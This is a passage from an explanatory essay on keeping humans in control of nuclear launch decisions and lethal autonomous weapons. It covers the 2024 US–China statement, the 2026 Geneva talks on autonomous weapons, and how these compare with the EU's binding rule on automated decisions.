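In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment, too, limits only who or what may make the decision, so a leader who deliberately started a nuclear war would not violate it.

The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so either government could abandon it without breaking any law. It also doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. It still has some value, because each government has its own reasons to keep the commitment, since a mistaken launch would be a disaster for the country that launched. Officials can also cite the public promise if a general proposes to automate the decision.

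A pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover the information behind that decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack, and sees only an AI system's assessment that missiles are on the way, would formally decide, but much of the real authority would lie with the system. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government made a broader commitment to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

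In their paper against full autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues recall a 1980 false alarm in which American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Officers compared the report with other warning systems, which showed no attack. The officers' control over the weapons was useful because they had an independent way to find out that the computers were wrong.

### Autonomous weapons

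Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. Governments have discussed them for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next.

Many states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to the title of a report by Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for one (*98 States support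 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the conference could not agree to start negotiating a new treaty protocol, but decided that experts should go on drafting rules until 2028. Whether the rules will be legally binding depends on what the experts recommend. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology.

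Supporters of these weapons make a serious argument that if a machine could follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened soldiers, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths, much as refusing a better diagnostic system harms patients. Adewumi and colleagues criticise Riesen's 2022 version of this argument for not stating whose laws of war the weapons would follow or how anyone could confirm that they followed them reliably. The second criticism seems stronger, because armies can test a weapon on a range, but an enemy will try to create the conditions that the test left out.

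One proposed standard is "meaningful human control", which in the version Adewumi and colleagues discuss includes keeping the power to suspend an attack. This standard addresses who holds authority, and it would also make some deliberate atrocities harder, because a commander who wants to massacre civilians would need people to carry out the order, and they may refuse. But he could still commit a massacre with weapons that soldiers aim, and a rule on autonomy alone would not forbid that.

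### Strict rules for small decisions

| Line | What people have to keep | Malice or authority? | How binding is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Decisions that seriously affect a person, with three exceptions | Authority | Law, which courts and regulators enforce |
| US and Chinese statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Authority | A political promise that nobody inspects |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Authority, in the rules under discussion | It continues the talks; the status of any rules is open |

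The strictest of these rules protects people from the mistakes that are easiest to repair. For example, a bank that wrongly automates a loan refusal may have to pay a fine and reconsider the loan. The American and Chinese limit on automating nuclear strikes has no legal force, even though a strike can't be undone.

Enforcement explains much of the difference. The EU can make the same rule for every bank in its territory and demand to see how a bank reached its decisions. No authority has that power over rival armies, and a drone that waits for a soldier's approval may look identical from outside to one that does not, since the two could differ only in a software setting. A country that accepted a limit on such weapons would have to trust its enemies not to change that setting during a war, when a faster response might decide a battle.
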